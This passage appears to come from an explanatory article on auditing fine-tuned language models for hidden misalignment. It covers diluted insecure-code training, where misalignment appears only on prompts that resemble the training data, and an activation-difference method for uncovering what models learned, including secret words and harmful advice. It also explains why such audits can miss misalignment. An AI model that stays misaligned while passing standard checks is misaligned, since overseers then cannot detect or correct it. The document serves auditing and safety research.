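Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training mixture barely reduced misalignment on prompts that resembled the code. On the standard questions, even the model trained on the 90% mixture would have seemed almost harmless. Later fine-tuning an affected model on 10,000 good examples also left some of this hidden misalignment in place.

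Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' control data, in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. This time the model did show misalignment when the test prompts included cues from the training prompts. At least in that model, the stated purpose seems to have limited where the misalignment appeared rather than preventing it.

An audit should ask each question twice, once in plain conversation and once in the format and setting of the training data. This doubles the number of answers to score. It also covers only the settings the developer thinks to try, and a few bad examples in a large dataset may have features nobody noticed. Usage data can help after release, as it did when OpenAI compared how often its model mentioned goblins under different personality settings.

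### Reading the training objective from activations

An auditor can look for traces of the training inside the model instead of guessing which prompts might reveal a change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that requires the model before and after fine-tuning, but not the training data. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each sample and averaged the difference between the two versions at each position.

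The researchers interpreted these differences in two ways. First, they converted each difference into the words it most strongly promotes. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. With this change, the Qwen model wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

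To test whether these clues are useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The 33 models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuning had taught them false facts, harmful advice, a preference for cats or a secret word. Compared with agents that could only question the models, the agent with the clues did more than twice as well at identifying the general objective and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

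A developer who chose the training data already knows its main subject, so the method is more useful for outside audits or for finding an unintended theme in a large dataset. The method can reveal the source but does not list the targets. The agent that examined the financial model did report that the model also recommended extreme risks outside finance, but the agent could question the model as well as read its activations. An auditor who has identified the source can look up its row in a transfer map and test the targets listed there. Persona vectors could help with those tests, because they measure particular traits rather than search for an unknown subject.

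The traces seem to come from overfitting. Every example in these datasets shares a theme, so the model learns to favour that theme everywhere, even at the start of an unrelated text. When the researchers removed the shared difference, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model also learned the intended objective less well.

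This seriously limits audits, because developers usually train on mixed data. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the standard questions didn't detect misalignment when the training data was diluted, and here dilution makes the subject of the training hard to detect in the activations. An auditor who finds no trace therefore can't conclude that the training was harmless.

The researchers also warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for broadly trained models, such as base models that have been trained into chat assistants. This objection also applies to transfer maps, because most available maps come from models that learned one task or trait from a small, uniform dataset. Some of the spillover in those models may come from the same overfitting. A developer could check this by repeating a few rows of the map with the trait examples mixed into ordinary assistant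 data, while keeping the on-target effect about the same. If an effect disappears in the mixture, the developer should not use it to choose tests for a real model, unless it returns when the prompts resemble the trait examples.
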